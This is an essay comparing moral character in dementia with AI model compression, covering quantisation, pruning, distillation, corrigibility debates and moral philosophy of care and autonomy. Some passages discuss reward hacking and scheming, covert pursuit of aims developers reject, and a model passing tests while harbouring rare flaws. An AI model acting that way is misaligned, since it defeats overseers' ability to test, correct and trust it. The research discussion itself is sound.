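# Moral Character in Dementia as an Analogy for Compressed AI

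## The argument from dementia to compressed AI

Dementia is a lasting decline in memory, reasoning or other mental abilities, caused by brain disease and severe enough to interfere with ordinary life. The decline is rarely even. Some patients lose most of their memory and intellect but are still described as kind by their relatives, while others keep much of their intellect and stop caring about the people around them. Engineers compress a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model to make it smaller or cheaper to run. The model can also lose some of its abilities in the process, so anyone who relies on it has reason to ask which abilities it loses first. The argument from dementia to compressed AI is an analogy. Kindness sometimes outlasts intellect in a person, so a model's good intent might outlast its skill.

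Good will here means a stable motive to benefit others and avoid harming them, however skillfully a person or system acts on it. Competence means the ability to achieve one's aims, and it includes memory, knowledge, planning and reasoning. A person can have good will without competence, like a forgetful host who offers a guest the same cup of tea three times, or competence without good will, like a skilled swindler.

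In a September 2015 *Wall Street Journal* column, *Is Our Identity in Intellect, Memory or Moral Character?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik described a case of the first kind. Her mother-in-law, Edith, had died that summer at 93 after five years with Alzheimer's disease. By the end Edith had forgotten almost everything, including her children's names, and had lost her quick mind and her love of literature and history. But she was still warm, if anything more noticeably so with age, Gopnik thought, and to her children she was still Edith. In contrast, a typical patient with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) may remember the names of family members but be indifferent to them, and may insult strangers, lie or steal, having never done so before.

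Gopnik wrote the column to report a survey by Strohminger and Nichols (2015), a psychologist and a philosopher who asked relatives how far patients with three different diseases still seemed to be the same people. Her subject was therefore personal identity, and she did not claim that kindness is harder to destroy than intellect. Edith's story is also a family's recollection of one woman, without measurements. It shows what lasting good will would look like, but not how common it is.

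### Three diseases

Alzheimer's disease is the most common form of dementia. It usually begins with loss of memory for recent events, because the early damage falls heavily on the hippocampus and nearby parts of the temporal lobes, which the brain uses to form new memories. Trouble with words, planning and finding one's way tends to follow. The disease affects more than intellect, and the list of typical symptoms that Strohminger and Nichols showed to relatives also included apathy, blunted emotions, agitation and delusions.

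BvFTD is a disease of the frontal and anterior temporal lobes that begins with changes in conduct, empathy and personality. It is one form of frontotemporal dementia (FTD), a family of diseases that affects far fewer people than Alzheimer's and tends to start at a younger age. Strohminger and Nichols list dishonesty, inappropriate behaviour, reduced empathy and less concern for social norms among the effects of bvFTD. They quote one patient's wife, who felt "as if a different person has crawled into [his] skin". The disease also affects the intellect to some extent, and patients can be distractible and lose vocabulary and, in some cases, memory.

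Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control voluntary muscles. Patients grow weak, their speech slurs, and in time they have difficulty swallowing and breathing. Gopnik's description of ALS as a loss of movement that spares other capacities is slightly oversimplified. Strohminger and Nichols chose ALS as a comparison because its effects are largely motor, but they note that it sometimes affects the mind and that many ALS patients also meet the diagnostic criteria for FTD. ALS also illustrates why a drop in helpful behaviour does not by itself show a drop in good will. A paralysed patient may long to comfort a crying grandchild but be unable to lift an arm.

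### Three methods of compression

A language model is a neural network that stores what it has learned in weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. A model may have many billions of them. There are three main ways to make a model cheaper to run.

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. In a simple version, the engineer picks a step size *s*, divides each weight *w* by it, and stores the result rounded to a whole number *q*. The model then computes with *s* × *q* in place of *w*, which introduces a small rounding error in almost every weight. Four bits allow only 16 different values of *q*. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 gigabytes at four.

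Pruning removes weights, units or whole layers. The crudest rule is to delete the weights nearest to zero, on the assumption that they contribute least. More careful rules are based on estimates of how much each deletion would change the model's output. Engineers often then train the model a little more to recover some of what it lost. Of the three methods, pruning looks most like the death of brain cells, but an engineer tries to pick parts the model can spare.

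Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. For any stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If the teacher's probabilities are *p* and the student's are *r*, training commonly minimizes the sum of *p* log(*p*/*r*) over all possible next tokens, which is zero when the two agree exactly. A simpler method trains the student on text that the teacher wrote. The teacher does not decline under either method. The student has its own weights and can acquire any of the teacher's good will only through the teacher's outputs.

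### Why good intent has to survive distillation

Whether a model's character survives compression matters commercially because a developer may test a large model at length and then offer the public a compressed version. The test results apply to that version only as far as it behaves like the original. The question also matters for AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems whose aims match those of the people they serve. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a training scheme, iterated amplification and distillation, that would fail if good intent did not survive repeated distillation.

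Ajeya Cotra describes the scheme in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, starting with a trade-off. A model trained to imitate a human expert is less likely to have harmful aims, but it does not get much better than the expert. A model trained to pursue some broad measure of success can outperform people, but the measure is only a proxy for what they want, and the highest-scoring behaviour could be disastrous by their own standards. Christiano's idea was to exceed human ability using only the safer, narrower kind of training.

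It goes like this. A human overseer, H, trains a first model, A(0), to do a job roughly as H would do it; Cotra's example is the job of a personal assistant. H then works with many copies of A(0). One copy finds a time for the client's meetings, another chooses lunch, a third balances the budget, and H puts the results together. This is amplification, and the combined system is slow and expensive but makes better decisions than H or A(0) alone. Next comes distillation, which trains a new model, A(1), to reproduce quickly what the combined system does. H then works with many copies of A(1), and the cycle starts again:

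A(t+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, A(t)))

Each new model is more capable than its predecessor but weaker than the slow system that trained it. Cotra compares the process to AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. A slow search through possible moves improved on the initial output of the program's neural network, and the network then learned to predict the search's results.

One condition she thinks necessary is that distillation robustly preserve alignment. The fast model must behave as its overseer would have, without gaining new harmful aims or losing important parts of what the overseer values. Small failures could add up over repeated rounds. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each round kept 99 per cent of whatever makes a model well-intentioned and that nothing repaired the loss. About 60 per cent would be left after 50 rounds.

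Christiano thought that corrigibility would repair it. *Corrigibility* (2017) uses the word broadly for an AI's willingness to accept correction, which includes helping its makers find their mistakes, keeping them informed and leaving them in control. An AI with a slightly distorted copy of its makers' values would ordinarily pass the distortion on to any successor it built. Christiano argued that a corrigible AI would not, because even a rough understanding of the makers' wishes is enough to know that they would want that understanding improved. The errors would therefore shrink from one generation to the next. He called the range of starting points from which this happens a broad "basin of attraction", the mathematical term for the set of states from which a system ends up in the same place. He also compared it to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam.

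One step in Christiano's reasoning resembles the dementia argument. He wrote that an AI does not need an especially accurate model of human preferences to predict that people want a robot to turn off when they press the off button, or that they do not want it to lie to them. If that is right, basic good conduct takes little capacity. But Christiano also expected an AI to make fewer mistakes in such predictions as it became smarter, which gives some reason to expect more mistakes from a model that compression has made less capable. The basin also depends on somebody, human or machine, noticing errors and correcting them, and a freshly quantised model gets no correction unless an engineer tests it and trains it again. Christiano granted that some small changes to a mind would push it out of the basin, and that learned corrigibility does not protect adequately against failures of reliability.

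Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Christiano credits with bringing the concept into AI research, doubts that training can produce the desired disposition. He thinks a system trained towards a target will mostly conform to it but depart from it in odd places, on inputs that look ordinary to the people who prepared the training data, much as an imperceptible change to a photograph can make an image classifier mislabel it. He does not think more computing power would remove these departures. He also regards deference as unnatural for a mind. *Corrigibility* quotes his warning that an AI which seemed corrigible below human level might behave in unforeseen ways when it reconsidered the same principle at a higher level of intelligence. Christiano answered that retraining can deal with ordinary errors on new inputs. The hard requirement, he argued, is only that the system never fail catastrophically, which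 allows it to keep a wide margin between its behaviour and anything irreversible.

Both men had in mind systems that grow more capable, so the only part of their dispute that bears on compression is Yudkowsky's claim about approximate conformity. If a model's conduct is close to good but has flaws in unknown places, then rounding or deleting its weights may shift those flaws, and the original training doesn't guarantee that they shift somewhere harmless.

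Jeremy Gillen objects to the basin picture as an account of engineering. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, he imagines a shipbuilder who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake but must promise the customer that it will survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear. Tests on the lake expose leaks and drag, which the builder fixes. Further tests there reveal little, and addressing the remaining risks (rusted bolts, stresses that no lake can produce) requires a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. Gillen thinks that AI developers have no such theory. They can train against a visible fault until it disappears without finding out whether they removed its cause or taught the model to pass the test. One commenter asked why an AI could not flag a problem as it began to encounter it. Gillen conceded that this might sometimes happen but expected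 most such changes to be too quick or too messy to catch.

Compression is less worrying than the case that worries Gillen, in which AI systems help to redesign themselves, because engineers can test the compressed model itself before anyone uses it. But the tests will cover only some of the situations users bring, so a model that has lost good will in rare situations could pass them all.

Stuart Armstrong objects instead that helping people properly may take a great deal of understanding. In *The limits of corrigibility* he describes a valet whose ageing billionaire employer asks for the family photograph albums while deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The valet can sway the decision by choosing which pictures go on top. To choose fairly, he has to know what his employer really values, and Armstrong makes this harder by supposing that the old man is going senile, half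 knows it, and wants to decide as he would have in his prime. A commenter replied that corrigibility consists of wanting to help, together with certain requirements on ability. That reply separates good will from competence, but it also implies that good will alone would not make the valet safe to rely on. Another participant feared that small errors in an AI's understanding of how a person wants his values to develop could compound, with no basin of attraction to correct them. Christiano accepted that the basin exists only relative to what the person wants at the time.

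### The argument in premises

None of these writers argues from dementia, and no published work appears to state the whole argument. It can be reconstructed as follows.

1. In some human beings, good will outlasts competence.
2. It does so because good will needs less capacity than competence, or because the brain stores it more robustly.
3. Compression resembles cognitive decline in the respects that matter.
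4. Therefore good will in a model should outlast the model's competence.

Premise 1 is modest, since a few well-documented patients would establish it, but documenting them is difficult. A researcher would need an account of the patient before the disease from somebody who knew them well, and later evidence of motive and conduct alongside tests of memory and reasoning. Kindness during the illness is not enough, because the patient may not have been kind before it. In *Would You Rather Lose Your Morals or Your Memory?*, Strohminger told The New Republic about a woman she knew who had not been very nice before her illness and became "really, really nice" as it took hold. An observer who met her only then might have taken her for another Edith, even though her character had changed.

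The argument depends most on premise 2, which gives the reason for expecting the human pattern to recur in a machine. A strong rival explanation is that perhaps Edith's disease did less damage to the parts of the brain on which her warmth depended. In that case her kindness lasted because of where the disease struck, and nothing follows about how much capacity kindness takes or how firmly the brain holds it. This explanation is hard to dismiss because in bvFTD the disease strikes elsewhere and concern for others goes early. A defender of premise 2 could reply that even a faculty that needs little capacity and is firmly held will fail if the damage lands directly on it. To support that reply, the defender would need to show, in patients with damage in many different places, that good will declines more slowly than competence as the total damage grows. Evidence that long practice turns kind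 responses into habits, and that habits outlast deliberate reasoning, would also help, though it would support only the half of the premise about how kindness is stored.

Evidence for premise 3 has to come from inside the models. Rounding every weight slightly is unlike the death of cells in one brain region, and training a student model is unlike either. Outward resemblance matters less than whether the feature that protects good will in a patient, once premise 2 has identified it, also exists in a neural network and gives similar protection against rounding, deletion or copying. If that feature were redundancy, for example, researchers would look for signs that a model's good conduct depends on many interchangeable weights while its skills depend on a few irreplaceable ones.

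Experiments can test the conclusion directly. It predicts that, as compression increases, a model keeps a larger share of its original good will than of its original competence. The two shares come from different tests, however, and pairing an easy test of good will with a hard test of competence would give the predicted result whatever had happened inside the model. Researchers often use a model's refusal to carry out requests as a rough measure of safety. But a model may refuse out of a shallow habit of wording, and a badly damaged one may refuse because it has misunderstood the request. The prediction also assumes that the original model had good will.

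If the explanation in premise 2 applied to all motives, bad intent would be as durable as good intent. Some safety researchers hope that distillation can leave bad motives behind. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers training a student on a stronger model's outputs after filtering out any reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring to do well in training). The student might then acquire the teacher's ability without its scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that its developers would reject. This would require skills to transfer through distillation more readily than motives do, which is close to the opposite of what the dementia argument predicts.

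## Whether good will can exist without intelligence

Premise 2 of the dementia argument is that good will and competence are separable, and one version adds that good will needs less capacity than competence does. Whether that is right depends partly on what a person must understand to have good will.

Suppose a forgetful man notices that his wife has a headache. He hates to see her in pain, so he brings her two tablets, but he takes them from his own blood-pressure medication by mistake, and she faints. If a doctor asked him that evening whether people should look after a sick spouse, he would say that of course they should.

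"Moral character" can refer to any of four things here. The first is moral knowledge, a grasp of general norms such as helping people in pain, and the man has it. The second is judgement, the ability to see what a norm or a concern calls for in a particular case, and his failed at the cabinet. The third is care, which means being moved by another person's good for its own sake, and he went to the cabinet because he cared. The fourth is conduct, and his harmed her.

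Other combinations of the four are possible. A husband with no feeling for his wife might recite the same norm and know exactly which tablets she needs, yet stay in his chair. Or he might bring the right ones only because her groaning interrupts a television programme, in which case he lacks only care. A woman too ill to put any moral rule into words might still fetch a blanket for someone shivering.

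Good will is a matter of caring about others, while judgement is a form of competence, and conduct depends on both. Researchers can observe only what patients do and say, so a patient who does badly on a questionnaire about moral dilemmas may have lost judgement but still care about others. But care depends partly on judgement. To want to comfort his wife, a man has to recognise that she is suffering and have some idea of what comfort is. Philosophers disagree about how much understanding good will requires.

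### Kant

In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), now usually called the *Groundwork*, Immanuel Kant claims that only a good will is good without qualification. He argues that intelligence, wit, judgement and courage are desirable, but their value depends on the will that uses them, because a bad will can turn any of them to harm. Coolness, for example, makes a villain more dangerous. A good will is good simply through its willing, whatever it brings about. Even if bad luck or poor natural endowments left it unable to achieve anything, Kant writes, "like a jewel, it would still shine by its own light" and keep its full worth.

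On this view, the wrong tablets do not make the man's will any worse, as long as he tried. Kant describes a good will as "the summoning of all means in our power", not "a mere wish". A man with dementia who looked as carefully as he could might meet that standard, because he has fewer means in his power, but a healthy man who couldn't be bothered to read the label would not.

In the jewel passage, Kant assumes that the good will is still there and asks what it is worth when it achieves nothing. He does not ask whether it would survive a disease that damaged the mind, so the passage is not an early version of the dementia argument, though it can look like one.

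Kant also means something narrower by a good will than a motive to benefit others. He writes that some people take a natural pleasure in spreading joy. In his view, their kindness deserves praise and encouragement but has no true moral worth, because it comes from inclination and not from duty. He then imagines that such a person becomes too sunk in sorrow to be moved by other people's troubles, but still rouses himself to help them because he ought to. Only this action, he says, has genuine moral worth. If Edith's warmth in her last years was a matter of temperament, Kant would have thought it amiable but without true moral worth.

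Kant thinks acting from duty takes little intelligence. A man in difficulty who is tempted to make a promise he will not keep need only ask whether he could want everyone in difficulty to do the same. He could not, since nobody would then believe promises. Kant says this needs no "far-reaching penetration", and he thinks ordinary people may do it as well as philosophers, who tend to confuse themselves. Still, the man has to keep in mind what he is about to do and why, imagine everybody doing it, and notice that the plan would then fail. Kant also concedes in the preface that applying moral laws takes judgement sharpened by experience. He later defines the will as "nothing but practical reason", by which he means the power to act on principles. By that definition, a patient who has lost this power has no will left to be good, even if she is still affectionate.

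Kant doubted that anyone could identify a good will with certainty. In his example, a shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as everyone else may be honest only because honesty is good for trade. Kant thought that even the strictest self-examination cannot rule out a hidden motive of self-love. This problem affects anyone who infers care from the conduct of a dementia patient or a language model, whether or not they share his low opinion of sympathy.

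### Aristotle

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, ties goodness to intellect much more closely. The argument of the sixth book runs roughly as follows.

1. Good action comes from choice, and choice combines a desire for some end with reasoning about how to reach it.
2. Virtue of character makes the end right. Practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about what is good for human beings, makes the means right.
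3. To be virtuous in the strict sense, a person must act from a right understanding of what to do, and not merely do what such an understanding would recommend.
4. Therefore nobody can be good in the strict sense without practical wisdom.

Aristotle also holds the converse, that nobody can be practically wise without being good, because wickedness distorts a person's view of what is worth aiming at. A bad person can at most be clever, meaning good at achieving whatever goals they set.

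By this standard the man at the cabinet has lost some virtue along with his judgement. He still has what Aristotle calls natural virtue, a disposition towards kindness or courage that people have from birth and share with animals. Aristotle says that without reason such dispositions are "evidently hurtful", and he compares a person who has them to a strong body that moves without sight and stumbles badly. The tablets fit the comparison, since a less devoted husband would not have given them to his wife, and she would have had only a headache.

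Practical wisdom, however, depends more on knowledge of particulars than on general principles. Aristotle observes that a man who knows that light meats are healthy, but not which meats are light, will do less for people's health than a man who knows that chicken is healthy. Knowledge of particulars comes with long experience, which is why he thought the young could become mathematicians but not practically wise. A grandmother with dementia may still have this kind of knowledge. She cannot explain what children need, but she picks up the one who is crying. Only studies of patients can show how long such knowledge lasts, because that depends on memory and habit.

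Aristotle remarks that practical wisdom, unlike a state of reason alone, cannot be forgotten. He sees vice as the threat to it, because pleasure and pain can ruin a person's judgement about what to do while leaving his knowledge of geometry intact. His remark comes close to the other version of premise 2, on which the brain stores good will more robustly than competence. But Aristotle does not discuss disease in this passage, and Alzheimer's is a hard case for him. A man who can't remember that his wife took her tablets an hour ago cannot deliberate well about whether to give her more, even if he wants exactly what he always wanted for her.

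### Arpaly and Huckleberry Finn

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks that a person can act well for the right reasons without recognising them as right. Her best-known example, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery. The adults around Huck have taught him that this is stealing from Jim's owner, and he believes them. He decides to turn Jim in, but when the chance comes he can't do it, and he concludes that he is a bad boy.

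Arpaly thinks that acting for the right reason is enough to give Huck's action moral worth, even though he could not state that reason and would deny that it was a moral one. During their time on the river, Huck has come to see Jim as a person much like himself. This stops him from handing Jim over, and it is also what makes handing Jim over wrong. Arpaly therefore rejects the view that Huck merely got lucky because a soft heart happened to get in the way of a corrupt conscience.

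If Arpaly is right, care can survive without moral knowledge, and a patient who gives strange answers about right and wrong may still respond to what matters. But not every warm response would show a good will. Huck's reluctance to turn Jim in has moral worth because it depends on something he has noticed about Jim. Edith's warmth would likewise have to respond to the people around her, for example by turning to concern when one of them was upset. If she had beamed at everyone regardless, Arpaly's argument would give no reason to credit her with a good will.

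Huck's mind is also intact. When two armed men come looking for runaways, he tricks them into thinking there is smallpox on the raft, and they keep their distance. His moral theory is terrible, but he reads people well and thinks fast. The example supports the claim that good will can exist without correct principles, which is much weaker than the claim that it can exist without intelligence.

### Dworkin on the authority of earlier wishes

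What survives dementia is a practical question in medical ethics, because doctors and relatives have to decide which of a patient's wishes to follow. One much-discussed patient is Margo, whom Andrew Firlik met when he was a medical student. *Advance Directives*, a paper on how to make decisions for people with dementia, recounts that she painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in what looked like random order, and did not seem able to remember people's names. Firlik also found her remarkably happy. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin considered what should happen if Margo, while well, had signed a document refusing life-prolonging treatment should she ever develop dementia. He thought that her doctors should follow it, both to respect her autonomy and for her own good.

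Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, asks why anyone should respect choices that are bad for the person who makes them. His answer is that autonomy lets people shape their lives by a coherent sense of character and conviction. He finds the common answer, that people usually know their own interests best, inadequate because autonomy also protects smokers who think they would be better off not smoking, and patients who give up a treatment so that somebody else can have it.

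The right belongs to people who have a general capacity to live in that way. This capacity is different from competence at a particular task, since someone who cannot manage her business affairs may be able to decide whether to enter a nursing home. But a patient whose choices systematically contradict one another, or express no coherent character, has lost the capacity that the right is meant to protect. Dworkin thinks this is plainly true of people with serious dementia. Their earlier decisions still have force, because control over a whole life includes control over how it ends. He calls this precedent autonomy, and it requires an actual decision by the patient, not a relative's guess at what would have suited the patient's former character.

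Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions. If the man is in his right mind and pleads for blood at the last moment, he has changed his mind, and doctors should give it to him. If an accident has temporarily deranged him and he would be appalled after recovering to learn he had been given blood, a transfusion would violate his autonomy even though he is asking for it. Dworkin thinks the patient with dementia resembles the deranged man. He admits that this has an austere result: if she earlier refused treatment and now begs to live, respecting her autonomy means denying her plea. He allows that doctors may find this inhumane, or have other good reasons to treat her, but says that treating her would still violate her autonomy.

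The argument from the patient's good depends on a distinction between experiential and critical interests, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains. Experiential interests are interests in how life feels, such as enjoying music or not being bored. Critical interests are interests in seeing what one values become a reality, like a parent's interest in a child's success. An experiential interest lapses when the person can no longer enjoy the thing, so nobody needs to bring dolls to a woman just because she loved them as a girl. A critical interest can last even when the person can no longer experience its satisfaction. If a sailor loved his wooden boat, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake after he dies. Dworkin believed that people with advanced Alzheimer's disease cannot form new critical interests, because they no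 longer have a sense of their life as a whole and so cannot try to make it better, which means their old critical interests still stand.

Dworkin was asking which of Margo's wishes should govern her treatment, so his argument doesn't imply that she could not be kind. But it does suggest that being committed to anything requires a grasp of one's whole life. If that is right, kindness late in Alzheimer's disease is at most a pleasant habit or feeling.

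### Jaworska on the capacity to value

Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts much of Dworkin's reasoning but rejects a crucial premise in each of his arguments. She argues that some patients with dementia can still generate critical interests and that some retain the capacity for autonomy. Her epigraph comes from the neuropsychologist A. R. Luria, who wrote that a man "does not consist of memory alone".

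Jaworska argues that critical interests come from valuing, which does not require a view of one's whole life. Valuing is more than wanting, since a smoker may want a cigarette and still wish that his craving would disappear. Somebody who values a friendship thinks that it would be a loss or a mistake to stop caring about it, and she is likely to think less of herself if she neglects it. A person can have that attitude today even if she cannot recount her past. Jaworska adds that the early damage to the hippocampus need not take away a patient's ability to regard something as good.

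One of her cases comes from the psychologist Steven Sabat. A woman with Alzheimer's disease who had lost track of the date took part in research on the disease. She explained that she knew she could have refused, but was willing if it would help her and other people. This is a more telling example than a love of music or gardening, because the woman values other people's good. Her remark alone could be a stock phrase left over from healthier days, but it is stronger evidence when combined with her taking part in the research.

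Jaworska's reply on autonomy divides Dworkin's capacity into two abilities, which her entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as holding values and acting on them in a complicated world. A patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may still be devoted to her family and believe in helping others, yet be too confused to do much about either. Jaworska thinks the values matter more, because autonomous decisions start from them, and that someone else can help with the rest. Such help can mean opposing what the patient wants. In another of her examples, a person with dementia badly wants a new truck and does not see that buying it would endanger the grandchildren's financial security. If the grandchildren matter more to him, a carer who talks him out of the truck is acting on his values. The man at the bathroom cabinet needed similar help from someone who could read the label.

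A defender of Dworkin can answer that a person who cannot direct her life by her own values is not governing herself, even if someone else helps her. The disagreement is over whether autonomy consists in having values or in directing a life by them. Seana Shiffrin also objects to Dworkin, holding that the exercise of will deserves protection as long as the patient can make choices and have preferences. On this view, even requiring the capacity to value is too strict. Jaworska's entry notes the possible reply that expressing a value has a different order of moral importance from expressing a preference.

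Other critics question the link between the patient and her earlier self. Rebecca Dresser argued that there is no point in serving past interests, since decisions can affect only the present and future. She also argued that after a drastic psychological change the patient may not be the same individual. Dworkin believed that identity survives even the most serious dementia, but he conceded that many of his conclusions would fail if it did not. Jeff McMahan accepts that the patient is the same person but thinks that a person's concern for her later self should weaken as the psychological ties between them weaken. He still gives priority to the earlier person's wish to die, partly because he doubts that a severely demented patient has a strong interest in continuing to live. Jaworska replies that the patient's interest in survival can outweigh the earlier self's interest in a fitting end to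 her life story, because a few years of senility can do only limited damage to a life that has otherwise gone well.

One can also accept that patients can value things and still give weight to what they used to value. *Remaining True to Ourselves* proposes a "Revision Model" as an alternative to two views, one that sets former values aside while a patient can still value things and one that holds that past attitudes never affect a person's present good. Walker and McMillan (2017), in *Memory, identity and dementia*, use Christine Korsgaard's account of personal identity to argue that Dworkin and Jaworska are each partly right. These disputes about authority largely don't affect Jaworska's psychological claim, because a patient could still value other people's good even if doctors ought to follow an advance directive she signed years before.

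### How much understanding care requires

*Holding on to Reasons of the Heart*, a later paper by Andrew Franklin-Hall and Jaworska, asks how much a person must remember and understand to love someone. It discusses a documentary that Deborah Hoffman made about her mother, Doris, who had Alzheimer's disease. Doris no longer knows that Deborah is her daughter and is astonished to hear it. But in another scene she struggles to describe what she feels when she is with Deborah and Deborah's partner, and says that "there's something close that's still with me and I'm grateful for it".

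Franklin-Hall and Jaworska build their account of love on caring. To care about somebody is to be disposed to worry when she is in trouble, be angry with anyone who harms her, feel relief when the danger passes and grieve if she dies. Each emotion makes sense only as part of a wider concern for her good. The pattern must be lasting and pervasive, unlike the mood of a casual sports fan on match days. Caring also shapes practical reasoning. A person who cares sees helpful actions as things to be done, even if she explicitly believes they are not worth doing, which is very nearly Huck's situation.

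They argue that love of this kind requires a sense of the other person as a distinct, lasting individual with a mind and interests of her own. It does not depend on detailed recall of shared events, extended reasoning, abstract thought or self-reflection. Doris seems to love Debbie in this way, since in the film she shows an enduring concern for Debbie's happiness and physical well-being. But she can no longer follow the complications of Debbie's career, so she understands less of what would be good for Debbie.

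The philosopher Niko Kolodny has a more demanding view of love, which he thinks partly consists in believing that one's relationship with the other person makes one's concern for her appropriate. This requires understanding that people can love for the wrong reasons and that reasons apply generally. He accepts that small children, who lack these concepts, have only "proto-love" for their parents, and the same would be true of Doris. He also imagines a biographer who marries the woman he wrote about and then loses all memory of their relationship in an accident. The biographer still admires the character he described in his book, but Kolodny would not expect him to love her.

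Franklin-Hall and Jaworska think that love depends less on an explicit grasp of reasons. A man can love a woman for her kindness without wondering whether kindness is a good reason, and people sometimes love without knowing what about the other person moves them. But they see a danger in confusing one person with another. If Doris mixed Debbie up with a figure on television and loved her for that figure's qualities, it would be doubtful whether Debbie was the one she loved.

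For premise 2, Aristotle's account is the least promising. Strict virtue includes practical wisdom, so it cannot remain once practical wisdom is lost. Natural virtue might, but a compressed model that kept only something like natural virtue could be dangerous because it was eager to help. Kant's good will can survive losing any ability to achieve things, but it ends when a patient can no longer act on a principle, and many patients are probably still affectionate at that point. On Arpaly's view, good will can last until the patient stops responding to the facts about other people that give her reason to help them. Dworkin's test was not meant for kindness, but if we applied it here, good will would end when the patient lost her sense of her life as a whole, which may be quite early. On Jaworska's view, good will could continue for as long as the patient still valued other people's good.

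A motive to benefit others is closest to what Franklin-Hall and Jaworska mean by caring about someone. If they are right, good will needs some understanding but much less than managing one's own affairs, and the first version of premise 2 is partly correct. This doesn't show that good will outlasts competence, because caring also requires emotional responses that competence often doesn't. A disease that destroys those responses, as bvFTD can, may end good will before competence.

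Good will is also unlikely to end all at once. As Doris's understanding of Debbie's life shrinks, her concern may narrow to whether Debbie is well and happy, and later to whether she is crying. Later still, a familiar person may soothe Doris even though she no longer understands that the person has interests of their own. Franklin-Hall and Jaworska would not call that love, just as they would not say that geese love each other because they form pairs. Relatives may judge differently. A daughter who counts a squeeze of the hand as kindness might say her mother stayed kind to the end, while a brother who looked for some response to other people's needs might say she had stopped being kind a year earlier.

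## Moral traits and judgements of identity

Families often say that a relative with dementia is still herself, or that the person they knew has gone. Psychologists have studied which changes prompt such remarks. They usually find that people treat a moral change as a greater change of identity than a loss of memory or skill, a pattern they call the moral-self effect. Gopnik's column about Edith relied on this finding. Whether the finding supports premise 1 at all, the claim that good will outlasts competence in some people, depends on what the researchers asked.

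### Five imagined changes

*The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five online experiments with American volunteers. In the first, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who needs new brain tissue after a car crash. Each volunteer read one of five endings. In one, Jim thought and acted as before. In each of the others, he had lost one thing: his ability to recognise objects, his memories of life before the accident, all his desires, or his moral conscience. In the last case, he could no longer judge right from wrong, and other people's suffering did not move him.

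The volunteers then rated the statement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when nothing had changed, 2.7 when he could not recognise objects, and 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or his desires. When he had lost his conscience, it was 4.8, the only average on the side of disagreement. This ending takes away judgement and care together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more to the volunteers.

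The other experiments used different stories. In the second, 209 people imagined 62 pills, each of which permanently removed one trait, and rated how much each pill would change a person. In the third, 318 people imagined that a man's soul had moved into a new body and rated which of his traits would go with it. In the fourth, 118 people imagined that someone had been reincarnated with his "true self" intact. They saw ten pairs of traits, each with one moral and one nonmoral trait, and chose which of the two was more likely to have survived. In the fifth, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years and rated how much each of 56 changes would alter the friend's true self.

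| Experiment | What the numbers mean | Moral traits | Memory | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain transplant | 1 to 7; higher means less the same person | 4.8 | 3.7 | 2.7 (object recognition) |
| Pill | 0 to 100; higher means more changed | 60.7 | 39.2 | 37.7 |
| Soul in a new body | 1 to 7; higher means more likely to move with the soul | 4.73 | 4.21 | 2.36 |
| Reincarnation | how often volunteers chose each trait | 58.5% to 89.0% | not tested | not tested |
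| Old friend | 0 to 100; higher means more changed | 62.3 | 36.1 | 29.7 |

Moral traits ranked first in every experiment. Memory ranked above perception in three experiments, but in the pill experiment the two did not differ reliably. In the reincarnation experiment, volunteers chose even the least popular moral trait, wholesomeness, more often than creativity (46.6 per cent) or intelligence (38.1 per cent).

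The scores behind the averages for memory varied widely. In the pill experiment, forgetting how to ride a bicycle scored 20.4 and losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53.4. Losing the ability to recognise celebrities scored 18.9, but losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69.0, higher than losing empathy (64.3). Memory's modest rank in the table therefore does not mean that people would think it trivial to lose the ability to recognise loved ones, as can happen in Alzheimer's disease. Strohminger and Nichols conclude that memories matter to identity mainly because of their connection with personal relationships.

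The soul and reincarnation experiments show which traits volunteers thought belonged to a person's essence. Both stories assumed that this essence had survived and asked volunteers what would survive with it, so the answers are not evidence of how durable honesty or any other trait is. Volunteers who did not believe in souls ranked the traits in the same order as those who did.

Researchers are less certain why people give morality so much weight. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that one of the main reasons to keep track of individuals is to know who will make a good friend or partner, and that moral character is the best guide to this. Strohminger (2018) develops the idea in *Identity Is Essentially Moral*, arguing that perceiving identity is primarily a way of tracking moral agents. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) found some support for a social explanation. The more their participants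 expected a change to affect their relationships, the more they saw it as a change of identity. Both accounts explain the effect by what observers need to know about other people, not by how strong a trait is in the person who has it.

### The survey of patients' families

People may react differently to a real illness than to imagined pills and transplants. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) therefore recruited 248 relatives and friends of patients through online support groups. Of the patients, 76 had FTD, 114 had Alzheimer's disease and 58 had ALS. About three-quarters of the respondents described a spouse or partner, and most saw the patient every day. On average, they had first noticed symptoms eight years earlier.

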